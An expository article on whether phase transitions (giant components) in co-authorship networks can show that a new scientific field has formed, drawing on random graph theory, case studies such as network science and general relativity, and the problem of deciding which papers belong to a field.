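# Phase Transitions in Co-authorship Networks as Signs That a New Scientific Field Has Formed

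## Co-authorship networks and the idea of a field forming

A co-authorship network is a graph in which each author is a point and a line joins any two authors who have published a paper together. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, use these graphs to find the well-connected people in a discipline or the groups it divides into. In the late 2000s a few researchers proposed also using them to tell when a new scientific field has formed.

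Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight research topics, including string theory, quantum computing and prion disease, from their first papers onward. Early on, each topic's co-authorship network consisted of small groups with no links between them. Later, in the topics that succeeded, most authors belonged to one large connected group, a "giant component". The exception was cold fusion, a claimed form of nuclear fusion near room temperature, whose researchers published hundreds of papers but never formed a giant component. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied nine fields, none of which had failed. They claimed that fields go through the same kind of transition whatever their subject, and that scientists and policymakers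 might use it to recognise when a topic has become a field. They also described the giant component as containing nearly all authors, rather than the majority described in 2009.

### The vocabulary, on eight authors

Suppose eight people have published on a new topic. Ana, Ben and Chloe wrote one paper together, Dev and Ema wrote another, Finn and Gita wrote a third, and Hal published alone. Each pair of co-authors makes one link, so the three-author paper makes three links and the two-author papers make one each, for a total of five. Ana and Ben can write ten more papers together without adding a link, because in Bettencourt and Kaiser's version of the network, a link means only that two people have published together in the field at least once.

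A component is a set of authors who can all reach one another along links and who have no link to anyone outside the set. There are four here: Ana's group of three, the two pairs, and Hal. The mean degree is the average number of distinct co-authors per author. Every link gives a co-author to two people, so

mean degree = 2 × links / authors = 2 × 5 / 8 = 1.25.

The largest component holds three of the eight authors, a share of 37.5%.

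Now Chloe moves to Dev's laboratory and they write a paper together. That link merges their groups, so the largest component holds five of the eight authors, or 62.5%. Then Ema and Finn meet at a conference and write a paper together, which brings the largest component to seven authors, or 87.5%. The two new links have raised the mean degree only from 1.25 to 1.75, but the largest component's share of authors has more than doubled.

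Ana's group of seven, out of eight authors, is still not a giant component, because a giant component holds a large share of all authors and keeps that share as the network grows. If the topic attracted 800 people and Ana's group stayed at seven, it would be a small fragment of the network. This makes small fields hard to judge, since a large share of very few people may mean only that two or three friends wrote papers together.

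### A phase transition

Bettencourt and Kaiser describe the joining-up as a phase transition, the physicist's term for a change in the state of a whole system when some quantity crosses a threshold. Iron, for example, has no magnetism of its own above about 770 °C, its Curie temperature, because its atoms act as tiny magnets that point in every direction. A piece cooled from 1,000 °C stays unmagnetised for more than 200 degrees. Just below 770 °C, the atoms begin to line up over long distances, and the magnetisation rises steeply from zero.

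In the 2015 paper, the mean degree corresponds to temperature and the largest-component share to magnetisation. Below a critical mean degree, extra co-authorships only make small groups slightly bigger. Near it, they merge groups, and the share climbs fast. The critical value differs between fields, much as different metals lose their magnetism at different temperatures, but Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that the climb has the same mathematical form in every field. A field has only thousands of authors, while a gram of iron has about ten billion trillion atoms, so the share rises more gradually in a real network than in the theory, where the curve has a sharp corner. Much of the paper's mathematics corrects for this difference.

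### Discovery and invention

The historical account behind the threshold comes from Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described science as long stretches of routine work inside a shared framework, or paradigm, with occasional upheavals that replace it. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) take two stages from Kuhn in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report to the US Department of Energy. In *discovery*, a few scientists find something new, often by luck. They work separately, disagree about what they have found, and may all be wrong. In *invention*, a theory or technique makes clear what the finding explains or can do, and many people take it up, share a language, collaborate and exchange junior scientists. In the report's example, Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier each have a claim to discovering oxygen in the 1770s, and Lavoisier's account of burning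 as combination with oxygen then gave other chemists something to build on.

Kuhn used "discovery" and "invention" differently. In his chapter on oxygen, *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a discovery is a novelty of fact and an invention is a novelty of theory, and he calls the distinction "exceedingly artificial". Priestley thought his gas was nitrous oxide in 1774 and common air with less than its usual phlogiston in 1775. Chemists then believed that burning released phlogiston. Kuhn concludes that nobody can fully recognise a new thing without also working out what it is, so a discovery takes time and has no exact date. He also thinks Lavoisier may have had hints from Priestley, which makes oxygen a poor example of independent efforts. The bibliometric argument still holds, because it needs only a period of scattered work followed by a period of joint work. But the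 idea of two clean stages comes more from Bettencourt and Kaiser than from Kuhn.

Bettencourt and Kaiser measure invention rather than discovery for practical reasons. The first papers on a topic use vocabulary and references from older work, so a search that ignores what happened later will return too much noise. They think finding the first papers this way is "probably impossible". The value of a discovery also tends to become clear only in hindsight, often years later. Invention produces many papers by many people, and once a field is visible, its origin is usually easy to trace because the early literature is so small. However, an indicator of invention can detect a field only after its researchers have begun to work together, which is early for a funding agency or a university but late for the people in the field.

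### Why separate groups should join up

The main explanation for the giant component is that once two groups share concepts and techniques, members of one can contribute to the other's work. Before that, they have little to write about jointly. The 2008 report cites quantum computing, where the number of co-authors per author barely grew until new algorithms provided a common framework in the mid-1990s, and cold fusion, which never had a solid proof of principle. Treating a giant component as a sign that a field has formed means inferring shared ideas from a connected network, which is safe only if nothing else produces giant components.

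Their other explanation is that, in the second half of the twentieth century, scientific training came to rely on the postdoctoral position, a temporary research job after the doctorate. A postdoc publishes with one group, then moves and publishes with another, as Chloe did among the eight authors. Because links in the network never lapse, the two groups stay connected. Nearly every science now trains people this way, which might explain why fields as different as string theory and prion research go through a similar transition.

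Bettencourt and Kaiser also use postdocs to explain why some networks become denser faster than others. Biomedical postdocs stayed in each post about a third longer than those in physics and astronomy, so they would have created fewer links between institutions over the same period. The number of co-authors per author did rise more slowly in the two biomedical fields studied than in the three areas of theoretical physics. With only five fields to compare, this explanation is little more than a guess, and Bettencourt and Kaiser call it preliminary.

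An independent historical study, *The dynamics of collaboration networks and the history of general relativity, 1925–1970* (Lalli, Howey and Wintergrün, 2019), gives better support for the role of postdocs. The researchers identified 971 people who worked on Einstein's theory of gravitation and searched historical sources by hand for ties that databases miss, such as doctoral supervision and long collaborations that produced no joint paper. In the network with these ties added, a giant component began to form quickly around 1959 and 1960. That was well after the number of relativists had started to grow, but before the discovery of quasars in 1963, which popular accounts credit with reviving the subject. Lalli and colleagues judged postdoctoral movement between groups "essential" to the change. In the network based on joint papers alone, the average relativist had fewer than one co-author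 up to 1970, and they considered the results from that network hardly reliable.

The two explanations are compatible if laboratories hire postdocs mainly from groups whose methods they recognise, because shared concepts then influence who moves where, and those moves create the co-authorship links. If laboratories hire for general skill instead, movement between laboratories could by itself connect authors who have few ideas in common, and a giant component would be evidence about the academic job market. Bettencourt and Kaiser drew all their examples from the last decades of the twentieth century, after the postdoctoral system had spread around the world, so their data cannot be used to distinguish between the two cases.

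### Connection, critical mass and progress

People who ask whether a field has formed may be asking whether its co-authorship network is connected, whether it recruits enough people to sustain itself, or whether it is making progress, and these questions can have different answers.

The 2008 report acknowledges that a connected network, meaning one with a giant component, is not enough to show that a field has formed. US patents as a whole, and an entire preprint archive covering many subjects, go through similar transitions. The report therefore calls the transition probably necessary but not sufficient. Even its necessity looks doubtful, because *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of how social network science emerged, found no giant component in economic sociology, web science or social network analysis. Researchers in these areas collaborated in many scattered clusters.

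A field has critical mass when it keeps recruiting people and producing work without special support. Researchers who model recruitment as an epidemic estimate this by comparing how fast active members bring in newcomers with how fast people leave. A connected network is weak evidence of critical mass, because links in a cumulative network are never removed. If everyone in a well-connected field had quit ten years ago, its giant component would still be there. A field can also have many active researchers without a connected network. Physics Today's *Einsteinian ebbs and flows*, on the history of general relativity, reports that plenty of people worked on the theory between 1920 and 1950, generally on their own.

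A field makes progress when it answers questions and later work can rely on the answers. A list of authors doesn't show whether a paper was right, so any inference from the network to progress depends on the argument about shared concepts. General relativity again shows that the network can be a poor guide to progress. By 1970 the theory had returned to the mainstream of physics, but its co-authorship network was still in the sparse state that Lalli and colleagues describe.

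### Why people want an early sign

Funders want to find promising topics while they are still small. The Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which supported the 2008 report, promoted this research by asking what would have happened if electricity had been discovered 20 years earlier, assuming that the benefits would have been large. The report suggests that more contact between scientists might speed up discovery. But if a funder paid for exchanges and joint projects for this reason, co-authorship would become a less reliable sign of a new field, because the money would directly produce co-authorships whether or not the scientists came to share concepts.

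Some agencies had already tried to judge a field's age from its network. At the request of a committee of the US National Research Council, Börner and Ke (2005), in *Mapping the Social Network and Expertise of “Network Science” Researchers*, used 499 questionnaires to link 1,241 people by collaboration or by suggested invitation. The network had 228 components, the largest with 355 people (about 29%). Börner and Ke interpreted this fragmentation as a sign of a new research area and expected many of the components to join as it matured. They also proposed an online map that grant agencies could consult. Their analysis left out collaborators whom respondents had entered as free text, so some of the fragmentation may come from the survey. Communities based on collaboration may also differ from those based on subject matter. Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, grouped transportation researchers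 into communities by co-authorship and, separately, by the similarity of their papers. Co-authorship gave 172 communities and similarity gave 23, and the two groupings agreed only weakly.

It is an open question whether two young areas of AI research have become fields. One is interpretability, which tries to explain how trained AI models compute their outputs. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) surveys its mechanistic branch, which looks for the computations inside a neural network that give it a particular ability, partly so that people can be surer of how AI systems will behave.

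Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they reason, decide and pursue goals. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a conference planned for March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 people expected. The topics include decision theory, causality and the abstractions that agents use to model the world.

Researchers in interpretability and agent foundations argue about whether they have a field in Kuhn's sense. The post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* places interpretability at the stage where people gather facts more or less at random. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, disputed that general view in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), arguing that the area has a paradigm, has been through two "waves" within it, and has recently entered a crisis. There is less dispute in agent foundations.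 *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by the research group Dovetail, states that the group's researchers agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed concepts or methods. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote in *Agent foundations* (August 2025) that the area is still working out which mathematical objects to study. In a 2024 dialogue, *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, Alex and Elizabeth were unsure what having a paradigm would mean for work that resembles mathematics more than science.

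Growth does not settle such arguments. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described very fast technical innovation alongside outsiders' reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recalled in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that a person might understand. He said he did not learn much in the first half of that year. Any papers from months like those add authors and links to the network just as better papers do.

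Bettencourt and Kaiser recommend using the co-authorship network because it replaces a judgement about the contents of papers with a count that other people can repeat. In their theory, shared concepts join separate groups, so a topic without shared concepts should stay fragmented. Anyone who accepts both this theory and Dovetail's description should therefore expect to find no giant component in agent foundations.

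## Why a connected network appears suddenly

A giant component can form without any shared concepts, because enough random links between authors will produce one. Random graph theory explains why the change is so quick. When it accounts for scientists writing papers in teams, it also gives a reason why the critical mean degree differs between fields.

### Links placed at random

A random graph links each pair of N authors, where N is very large, with the same small probability, c/N. Each author then has c co-authors on average, a number called the mean degree. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded the theory of random graphs in the 1950s and 1960s.

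Let S be the share of authors in the giant component, and pick one author, Ana. She is outside the giant component only if none of her co-authors is in it. Her number of co-authors follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of many independent rare events, with mean c. Each co-author has a probability S of being in the giant component, so the number of her co-authors in it is also Poisson, with mean cS. Such a count comes out as zero with probability exp(−cS). The share of authors outside the giant component is therefore 1 − S = exp(−cS), which gives

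S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. When S is tiny, the right-hand side is close to cS. If c is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller than S for every positive S, so zero is the only solution and there is no giant component. If c is above 1, the right-hand side is larger than S when S is small but can never exceed 1, so the two sides are equal at some S between 0 and 1. That value is the giant component's share, which is about 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2.

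If we start with Ana and count her co-authors, then their other co-authors, and so on, each step multiplies the expected number of new people by c. The search therefore dies out when c is below the threshold of 1 and can go on indefinitely when c is above it. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) gives the average size of a randomly chosen author's component below the threshold as 1/(1 − c), which is 2 people at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. A new link at c = 0.5 usually joins a couple of people to a couple of others, but just below the threshold it often joins groups of a hundred or more, so a few extra co-authorships can change the whole network. Physicists call this change a percolation transition.

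### Papers come in teams

The formula fails for real papers because co-authors on the same paper are all linked to each other, whereas in a random graph a co-author's other links nearly always lead to new people. Suppose 1,000 teams of five each publish one paper, and nobody belongs to two teams. Everyone has four co-authors, and at c = 4 the formula predicts a giant component with 98% of the authors, but the largest component has only five of the 5,000.

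Newman and colleagues solve this by treating authors and papers as two separate kinds of point. Each author has some number of papers, k, and each paper has some number of authors, m. Authors are otherwise matched to papers at random. The question is then whether a search that goes from author to paper to author keeps growing.

Suppose the search has just reached an author through one of her papers. It is more likely to reach prolific authors, because someone with k papers is k times as likely to be on any given paper as someone with one. Allowing for this, the author has on average ⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩ other papers, where the angle brackets mean an average over all authors. By the same reasoning, each of those papers has on average ⟨m(m−1)⟩/⟨m⟩ other authors, where the average is over all papers. Multiplying the two gives the number of new authors the search reaches through each author, and a giant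 component exists when

⟨k(k−1)⟩/⟨k⟩ × ⟨m(m−1)⟩/⟨m⟩ > 1.

Van der Hofstad, Komjáthy and Vadon (2019) proved this condition in *Phase transition in random intersection graphs with communities*. They also proved that the network has only one giant component, because the second-largest component's share of authors shrinks to zero as the network grows.

For a worked case, let a fraction f of authors write two papers and the rest write one, and give every paper the same number of authors, m. An author with one paper adds nothing to ⟨k(k−1)⟩ and an author with two papers adds 2, so ⟨k(k−1)⟩ = 2f and ⟨k⟩ = 1 + f. The paper factor is simply m − 1. The condition becomes 2f(m − 1)/(1 + f) > 1, or

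f > 1/(2m − 3).

For a large connected network to form, more than one author in seven must write a second paper if papers have five authors each, and more than one in three if they have three.

We can find the size of the giant component much as we did for random links. In the five-author case, let r = 2f/(1 + f) be the probability that a co-author reached through a paper has another paper. Let u be the probability that a paper does not connect an author to the giant component through her four co-authors. This happens when each of the four either has no other paper or has one that doesn't lead there either, so u = (1 − r + ru)⁴. An author is outside the giant component if none of her papers leads to it, so the share of authors inside it is S = 1 − (1 − f)u − fu². Solving these equations gives the following.

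| Authors with a second paper | Mean degree | Share in the giant component |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | none |
| 15% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 62% |
| 25% | 5.0 | 82% |

The mean degree rises by less than a tenth between the second row and the last, while the giant component grows from an eighth of the field to four-fifths. Someone tracking only the average number of co-authors could easily miss the change.

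With two authors per paper, even f = 1 only reaches the threshold. Everybody then has exactly two co-authors, so the network consists of closed rings. Van der Hofstad and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem because the largest ring's share of the authors varies randomly, however large the network is. A vanishingly small proportion of authors with one paper is enough to destroy the giant component, and a vanishingly small proportion with four papers can connect almost everyone. A field that publishes in pairs therefore needs some authors with three or more papers to pass the threshold.

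Papers with one author create no links, so they add nothing to ⟨m(m−1)⟩. If half of all papers had one author and half had five, the paper factor would fall from 4 to 10/3, and the share of authors who must have two papers for a connected network to appear would rise from one in seven (about 14%) to about 18%.

Very productive authors make it easier for a giant component to form. An author with ten papers adds 90 to the sum behind ⟨k(k−1)⟩, where k is the number of papers an author has written. That is as much as 45 authors with two papers each. If every paper had five authors and everyone else wrote only one paper, about three such people per thousand authors would be enough for a giant component. So a few laboratory heads who work with many different people can connect a field in which most authors publish once.

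Team size also affects the mean degree at which the transition occurs. If nobody writes more than two papers, the critical mean degree is 2 for two-author papers, about 2.7 for three-author papers and about 4.6 for five-author papers. Bettencourt and Kaiser measured values between 1.65 and 4.01 in their nine fields, all well above the critical value of 1 for a purely random graph. Three areas of theoretical physics, where teams tend to be small, had low values (1.65 for cosmological inflation, 2.00 for string theory and 2.16 for cosmic strings). Carbon nanotubes had the highest value, with nanotechnology and H5N1 influenza not far below. Prion research is an exception, because it is laboratory work but had a value of only 2.03. Still, most of the variation looks like the result of differences in team size.

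The author–paper formula can mislead because it assumes people choose new co-authors for every paper. If the same five people wrote ten papers together, the formula would multiply nine other papers by four other authors and get 36, far above the threshold, although the group had no links to anyone else. Newman and colleagues compared their theory with real networks, including a physics preprint archive where the numbers of papers per author and authors per paper implied 16.7 co-authors per person, but the real average was 9.3. The gap was smaller in biomedicine, where the theory predicted 18.0 and the real average was 16.9. The researchers thought that scientists probably collaborate repeatedly with the same people. They recommended using the random graph as a null model, a baseline for measuring how real networks differ.

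### Newcomers and old collaborators

Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues (2005), in *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance*, built a model that includes repeat collaboration. Teams form one after another, and three quantities control who joins them. Team size is m, and p is the probability that a place on the team goes to an incumbent, meaning someone already in the network, rather than a newcomer. The third quantity, q, applies when a team that already has an incumbent adds another. With probability q, the new member comes from the past collaborators of an incumbent on the team, and otherwise from all the incumbents in the network. People who stay inactive for long enough drop out of the network.

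A team of only newcomers starts a new, isolated group, while a team with one incumbent adds people to an existing group. Two groups merge only when a team includes incumbents from both, so the network joins up faster when p is high and q is low. Guimerà and colleagues found a sharp transition at a critical value of p, which rises with q and falls as teams get larger. With four-person teams and q = 0.5, the simulated network consisted of many small groups at p = 0.10. At p = 0.30, close to the transition, the largest group was a thin, branching chain. At p = 0.60, it was a dense network containing nearly everyone.

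The researchers compared the model with data on Broadway musicals and on papers in selected journals from four sciences. A musical's team includes its composer, librettist and director. The musicals ran from 1877 to 1990, though the analysis focused on 1940 to 1985, when team sizes were steady. The papers date from 1955 to 2004.

| Field | Shows or papers | People | p | q | Largest-component share, real | Largest-component share, model |
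|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | 2,258 | 4,113 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 70% | 80% |
| Social psychology | 16,526 | 23,029 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 68% | 67% |
| Economics | 14,870 | 23,236 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 54% | 50% |
| Ecology | 26,888 | 38,609 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 75% | 84% |
| Astronomy | 30,552 | 30,192 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 92% | 98% |

This is a fair test because the largest-component share was not used to fit the model. The researchers took p directly from the proportion of incumbents in new teams, then simulated the model with different values of q until the proportion of repeat links matched the data. All five predictions were within ten percentage points of the observed shares.

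The model did much worse on individual journals. It missed the real share by more than 20 points in 11 of the 32 journals, and in each case the prediction was too low. For *Astrophysics and Space Science* it predicted 5%, but the real share was 60%. In eight journals no value of q could produce as much repeat collaboration as the data contained. Some large errors are expected near the transition, where a small mistake in p or q changes the result a lot. The model also selects incumbents without regard to how much they publish, so it may leave out some of the very productive people who connect real networks.

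Four of the five fields were close to the model's transition line, and astronomy was well clear of it. This suggests a long-established field may be only just connected, and that a modest rise in repeat collaboration could break it up. Guimerà and colleagues took a large component as evidence of an "invisible college", the informal web of contacts that links scientists at different universities. They also found that journals with higher citation rates tended to have more incumbents and less repeat collaboration in three of the sciences, but not in astronomy. These correlations don't show whether mixed teams write better papers or whether better-known researchers find it easier to join new teams.

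The model has no variable for ideas. Shared concepts could still bring the transition closer by lowering q, but larger teams would also bring it closer, and average team size grew in all four sciences over the period. A giant component might therefore appear because larger grants had led to larger teams. The simulation program NetLogo has a version of the model that plots the giant component's share of the people, which makes it easy to see the effect of team habits alone.

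### Three stages in a real field

Guimerà and colleagues studied fields that were already mature. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (Lee, Goh and colleagues, 2010) followed network science month by month from its beginning. The field took off after two papers on the structure of large networks were published in 1998 and 1999. Lee, Goh and colleagues collected every paper that cited either of these or any of three early reviews, which gave 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors between June 1998 and December 2008. They distinguish three stages in the network's evolution.

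In the first stage, small groups formed independently. Most of the people who would later have the most co-authors entered the field then.

In the second stage, a giant component formed and grew like a tree. Research groups were linked by a few people, and there was seldom a second route between distant branches. This stage began around July 2001, when the first international conference on the subject was held in Kiel and fewer than 250 people had published in the field. Growth was uneven. In December 2003, a single four-author paper joined a large separate component to the main one, and the average number of steps between two members jumped. Between February and March 2004, two papers by members of COSIN, a European research project, connected two distant branches and closed the first large loop, and the average dropped.

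The third stage began in 2006, as many more loops formed. The network became tangled, and the average distance between members settled at around seven steps even though the giant component kept growing. A regular international conference, NetSci, started the same year. By the end of 2008 the giant component held almost half of all authors, far from the "nearly all authors" in Bettencourt and Kaiser's definition, but network science already had the conferences and thousands of papers of an established field.

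Lee and colleagues suggest that the conferences and COSIN helped cause these changes. The two papers of early 2004 support this for COSIN, since all the authors who closed the loop belonged to it. The only evidence that the conferences helped is that the dates are close, and a growing field would probably organise conferences anyway.

The tree-like stage came from the way researchers choose co-authors. Only 2.8% of new links joined two separate components, and 4.7% joined two people in the same component who had not worked together before. The rest repeated old collaborations, brought newcomers into existing groups or started new groups. When two established authors formed a link, they already had a co-author in common 47% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. Links between people who share a co-author make a group denser without connecting it to other groups.

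To check this explanation, the researchers simulated a growing network. At each step, either a new group of three appeared, with a probability of about a third based on the data, or a newcomer joined an existing group. A link also formed at each step, either between an author and a co-author's co-author (about 85% of the time in the data) or between two more distant people. With these values, the simulated network went through the same tree-like stage. When the researchers cut the 85% to 20%, that stage disappeared and the network tangled at once. The real values also placed network science inside the transition region, which agrees with the finding that four of Guimerà and colleagues' five fields were near the line.

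A growing network can pass the threshold with fewer links than one in which all the authors are present from the start. In *Are randomly grown graphs really random?* (2001), Callaway, Hopcroft and colleagues add one point at a time and, with probability δ, link two random points. The giant component appears at δ = 1/8, or a mean degree of 0.25. A static random graph with the same distribution of links needs twice as many. Older points have had more time to collect links and tend to be linked to each other, so a well-connected core forms early.

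The giant component also appears much less abruptly in simple growing networks than in Erdős and Rényi's graph. In their graph, its share grows linearly just above the threshold, as roughly 2(c − 1). In simple growing networks, it grows so slowly at first that the curve is completely flat at the threshold, and *Universal Properties of Growing Networks* calls this onset "infinitely gentle". Measurements near the transition, such as the critical exponents that Bettencourt and Kaiser estimate, depend on the shape of this curve. If real fields follow the growing version, no one can date the first appearance of a giant component precisely, and the visible jumps in a field of a few hundred people will mostly come from single papers that merge two groups.

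Large loops are easier to date. In *Homological percolation transitions in growing simplicial complexes* (2020), Lee, Lee and colleagues extended the network science data to the end of 2017, with 21,653 papers and 32,016 authors, and counted loops using topology, the mathematics of shape. They treated each paper as a filled-in shape rather than a set of links, so that three co-authors of one paper did not count as a loop. The first loop in the largest component appeared in month 67, January 2004, when the field had nearly 1,200 authors and more than two years after the giant component had started to form. The number of loops kept rising for the rest of the period because new groups continued to appear and some joined the main network.

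In the 2010 study, Lee, Goh and colleagues also removed every link that its two authors had not renewed with a joint paper in the previous two years, about the length of a postdoctoral contract. Of the links made up to 2006, 86% had gone by the end of 2008. A giant component survived, with about a tenth of the authors, but only 272 of its 727 members at the end of 2006 were among its 1,195 members two years later.

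They repeated the analysis on four topics in physics. Two were growing areas of high-energy theory: the AdS/CFT duality (a conjectured equivalence between theories with and without gravity) and the Randall–Sundrum model of extra dimensions. Both developed much as network science had. The other two, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, had passed their peak in the 1990s. Once old links lapsed, the largest component in each held less than 1% of the authors, although papers still came out at a steady rate and new people kept joining.

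## Deciding which papers belong to the field

The calculations so far start from a list of a field's papers, and Bettencourt and Kaiser's lists for the same field differ widely. For H5N1 bird flu, they counted 604 papers by 1,281 authors for 1984 to 2005 in their 2008 report, and 86,885 papers by 66,629 authors for 1988 to 2011 in their 2015 paper. Bird flu research grew after 2005, but hardly 140-fold, so the later search probably included influenza research in general. For carbon nanotubes, their count fell from 30,521 papers to 13,500, although the period covered in 2015 includes all of the one covered in 2008. They do not explain either change.

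Both publications nevertheless give the same densification exponents for these fields, 1.05 for H5N1 and 1.17 for nanotubes. (The number of links grows as the number of authors raised to this exponent.) It is unclear whether the exponent depends so little on the field's boundary or whether the 2015 values come from the older lists.

### Searching by word

Most researchers start with a keyword search and have experts correct it. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues published their searches for six fields in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008). A plain search for "prion" returned papers about seabirds of that name, so they also required "protein", "amino" or "scrapie". For carbon nanotubes, they excluded papers containing "nanotubule", a word from cell biology, at the risk of losing a few nanotube papers that used it. For quantum computing, they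 searched only for phrases beginning "quantum comput", which would miss a paper on quantum error correction if no such phrase appeared in its title, abstract or subject terms.

A search can miss even a landmark paper because a field's first papers use borrowed vocabulary, a problem Bettencourt and Kaiser warned about. Research on carbon nanotubes took off after Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper *Helical microtubules of graphitic carbon*, but a title search for "nanotube" cannot find it, and the nanotube database starts in 1992. Stanley Prusiner and colleagues showed in 1982 that prions, which are misfolded proteins, cause scrapie, a brain disease of sheep. A search for "prion" alone would miss the earlier scrapie research, so Bettencourt and colleagues added a separate search for scrapie papers that don't mention prions, and their data go back to 1960. They knew which older subject to search only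 because they had hindsight, which isn't available for a field that is forming now.

Losing early papers is especially harmful because the transition can come early. Bettencourt and Kaiser put the critical point for prion research at only 61 authors. In a network that small, a few missing papers could shift the apparent date of the transition by years.

A broad query causes a different problem when two fields share a word. If Bettencourt and colleagues had searched for "inflation" to find papers on cosmological inflation (the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast), they would also have collected research on rising prices. The largest component might well have consisted of economists, and "inflation research" could have looked like a connected field before any cosmologist had used the word. A young field that shares its name with an established one can therefore appear to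 have a giant component that actually belongs to the older field.

Fields are harder to separate when they share authors as well as vocabulary. About 15% of authors who wrote on cosmic strings or cosmological inflation wrote on both, although the two were rival theories until the late 1990s. A search that covered both would probably produce a single connected network.

### Searching by citation

To exclude economics papers about inflation, Bettencourt and colleagues collected every paper that cited at least one of twelve landmark articles and reviews on cosmological inflation published between 1981 and 1999. This kind of search doesn't depend on vocabulary, but someone has to choose the landmarks. It misses papers that predate the landmarks or don't cite them, and it includes papers that cite one only in passing.

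Some researchers extend the search by repeatedly adding papers linked by citation to those they already have. *Visualizing a Field of Research* (2019) points out that if citations connect the whole scientific literature, enough repetitions will collect all of it. The analyst therefore has to decide when to stop, and that decision helps set the field's boundary.

Bettencourt and colleagues compared a keyword search for papers on cosmic strings with a citation search and reported that the results matched well, but they did not quantify the match. Two of them, who were experts on the subject, also checked the results by eye.

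### How far the methods disagree

Researchers who do give figures have found much less agreement. Méndez Isla, Mauro and Kozlowski (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research*, looked for papers that combine neuroscience with computer science. They built four collections:

- papers with keywords from both fields
- papers in one field's journals with the other field's keywords
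- papers that received at least 25% of their citations from the other field
- papers that made at least 15% of their references to the other field

The collections were of similar size, from 12,991 to 17,410 papers, but two searches could return almost entirely different papers. The overlap between any two collections, meaning the papers in both as a share of the papers in either, ranged from 3% to 54%.

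The researchers then read 522 papers from each collection. Precision, the share of these papers that combined the two fields, was between 40% and 62%. They could not directly measure recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search finds, because nobody knew the full set. Méndez Isla and colleagues instead pooled the relevant papers from their samples and found that each method accounted for between 30% and 52% of the pool. True recall is probably lower, since the pool excludes papers that all four methods missed. Keywords did better than citations on both measures. The collections that relied on citations and references also grew more slowly after 2010, which the researchers attribute to the time citations take to accumulate. Citation searches are therefore a poor choice for a field only a few years old.

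Papers that combine two disciplines are unusually hard to identify. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite an earlier search for marine science that reached 69% precision and 75% recall. But Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez (2019), in *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields*, also found that methods disagreed widely about which journals belong to nanoscience. They listed the field's journals in three ways, using a database's own subject category, clusters of papers that cite one another, and citation counts combined with journal titles. Of the 163 journals listed, only 44 were on all three lists. They also note that the simplest search, for words beginning with "nano", misses papers on graphene and fullerenes, two forms of carbon that are central to the field.

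Asking experts does not settle the matter either, because they disagree with one another. *Contextualization of topics* (2017) describes a seeming paradox in which experts can often say clearly what belongs to their field, while bibliometric methods struggle to reproduce the boundary. Muñoz-Écija and colleagues sent 50 nanoscience papers to specialists, 98 of whom completed the questionnaire, and the specialists did not agree unanimously on any paper. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts may therefore each have a clear boundary in mind but draw it in different places. Those who help to write a query also tend to add keywords from their own speciality.

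### What missing papers do to the network

The formula for team papers in the previous section gives an idea of how much recall matters. Take the five-author case in which a quarter of the authors had a second paper and the giant component held 82% of the field. Now suppose a search finds each paper with probability ρ. Someone who follows co-authorship links from author to author can only continue through papers that the search found, so the condition for a giant component becomes

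ρ × 2f(m − 1)/(1 + f) > 1,

where f is the share of authors with two papers and m is the number of authors per paper. With f = 0.25 and m = 5, ρ must be above 62.5%. If the search finds 80% of the papers, the giant component's share drops from 82% to about 56%. If it finds 60%, the field appears to have no giant component at all. The best of the four neuroscience searches found 52% of the pool.

Real searches don't miss papers at random. They may miss a whole laboratory that uses different words, or find every paper by a well-known group. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary search errors are large enough to hide a transition.

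### Letting a program find the fields

Drawing a field's boundaries by hand takes so much work that most researchers had tested the transition on about a dozen fields or fewer. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used a program to find the fields instead. They used 189,000 papers on condensed-matter physics (the study of solids, liquids and similar matter) posted on the online archive arXiv between April 1992 and June 2015.

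Citron and Way ran a topic model on the titles and abstracts. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Their model used no information about authors or dates. They set the number of topics to 50 and checked which field each one resembled. For example, they took the words "quantum", "qubit" and "entanglement" as a sign of quantum computing.

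A paper counted as part of a topic if the model assigned more than 0.6 of its content to that topic. The paper counts in the appendix add up to about 39,700, so nearly four papers in five belonged to no topic. The graphene topic has only 402 papers, although graphene was one of the most popular subjects in physics by the end of the period. The cutoff therefore gives a small core of each field. The results changed little when Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 45 and 55 topics, and with a looser rule that assigned each paper to the smallest set of topics covering half its content.

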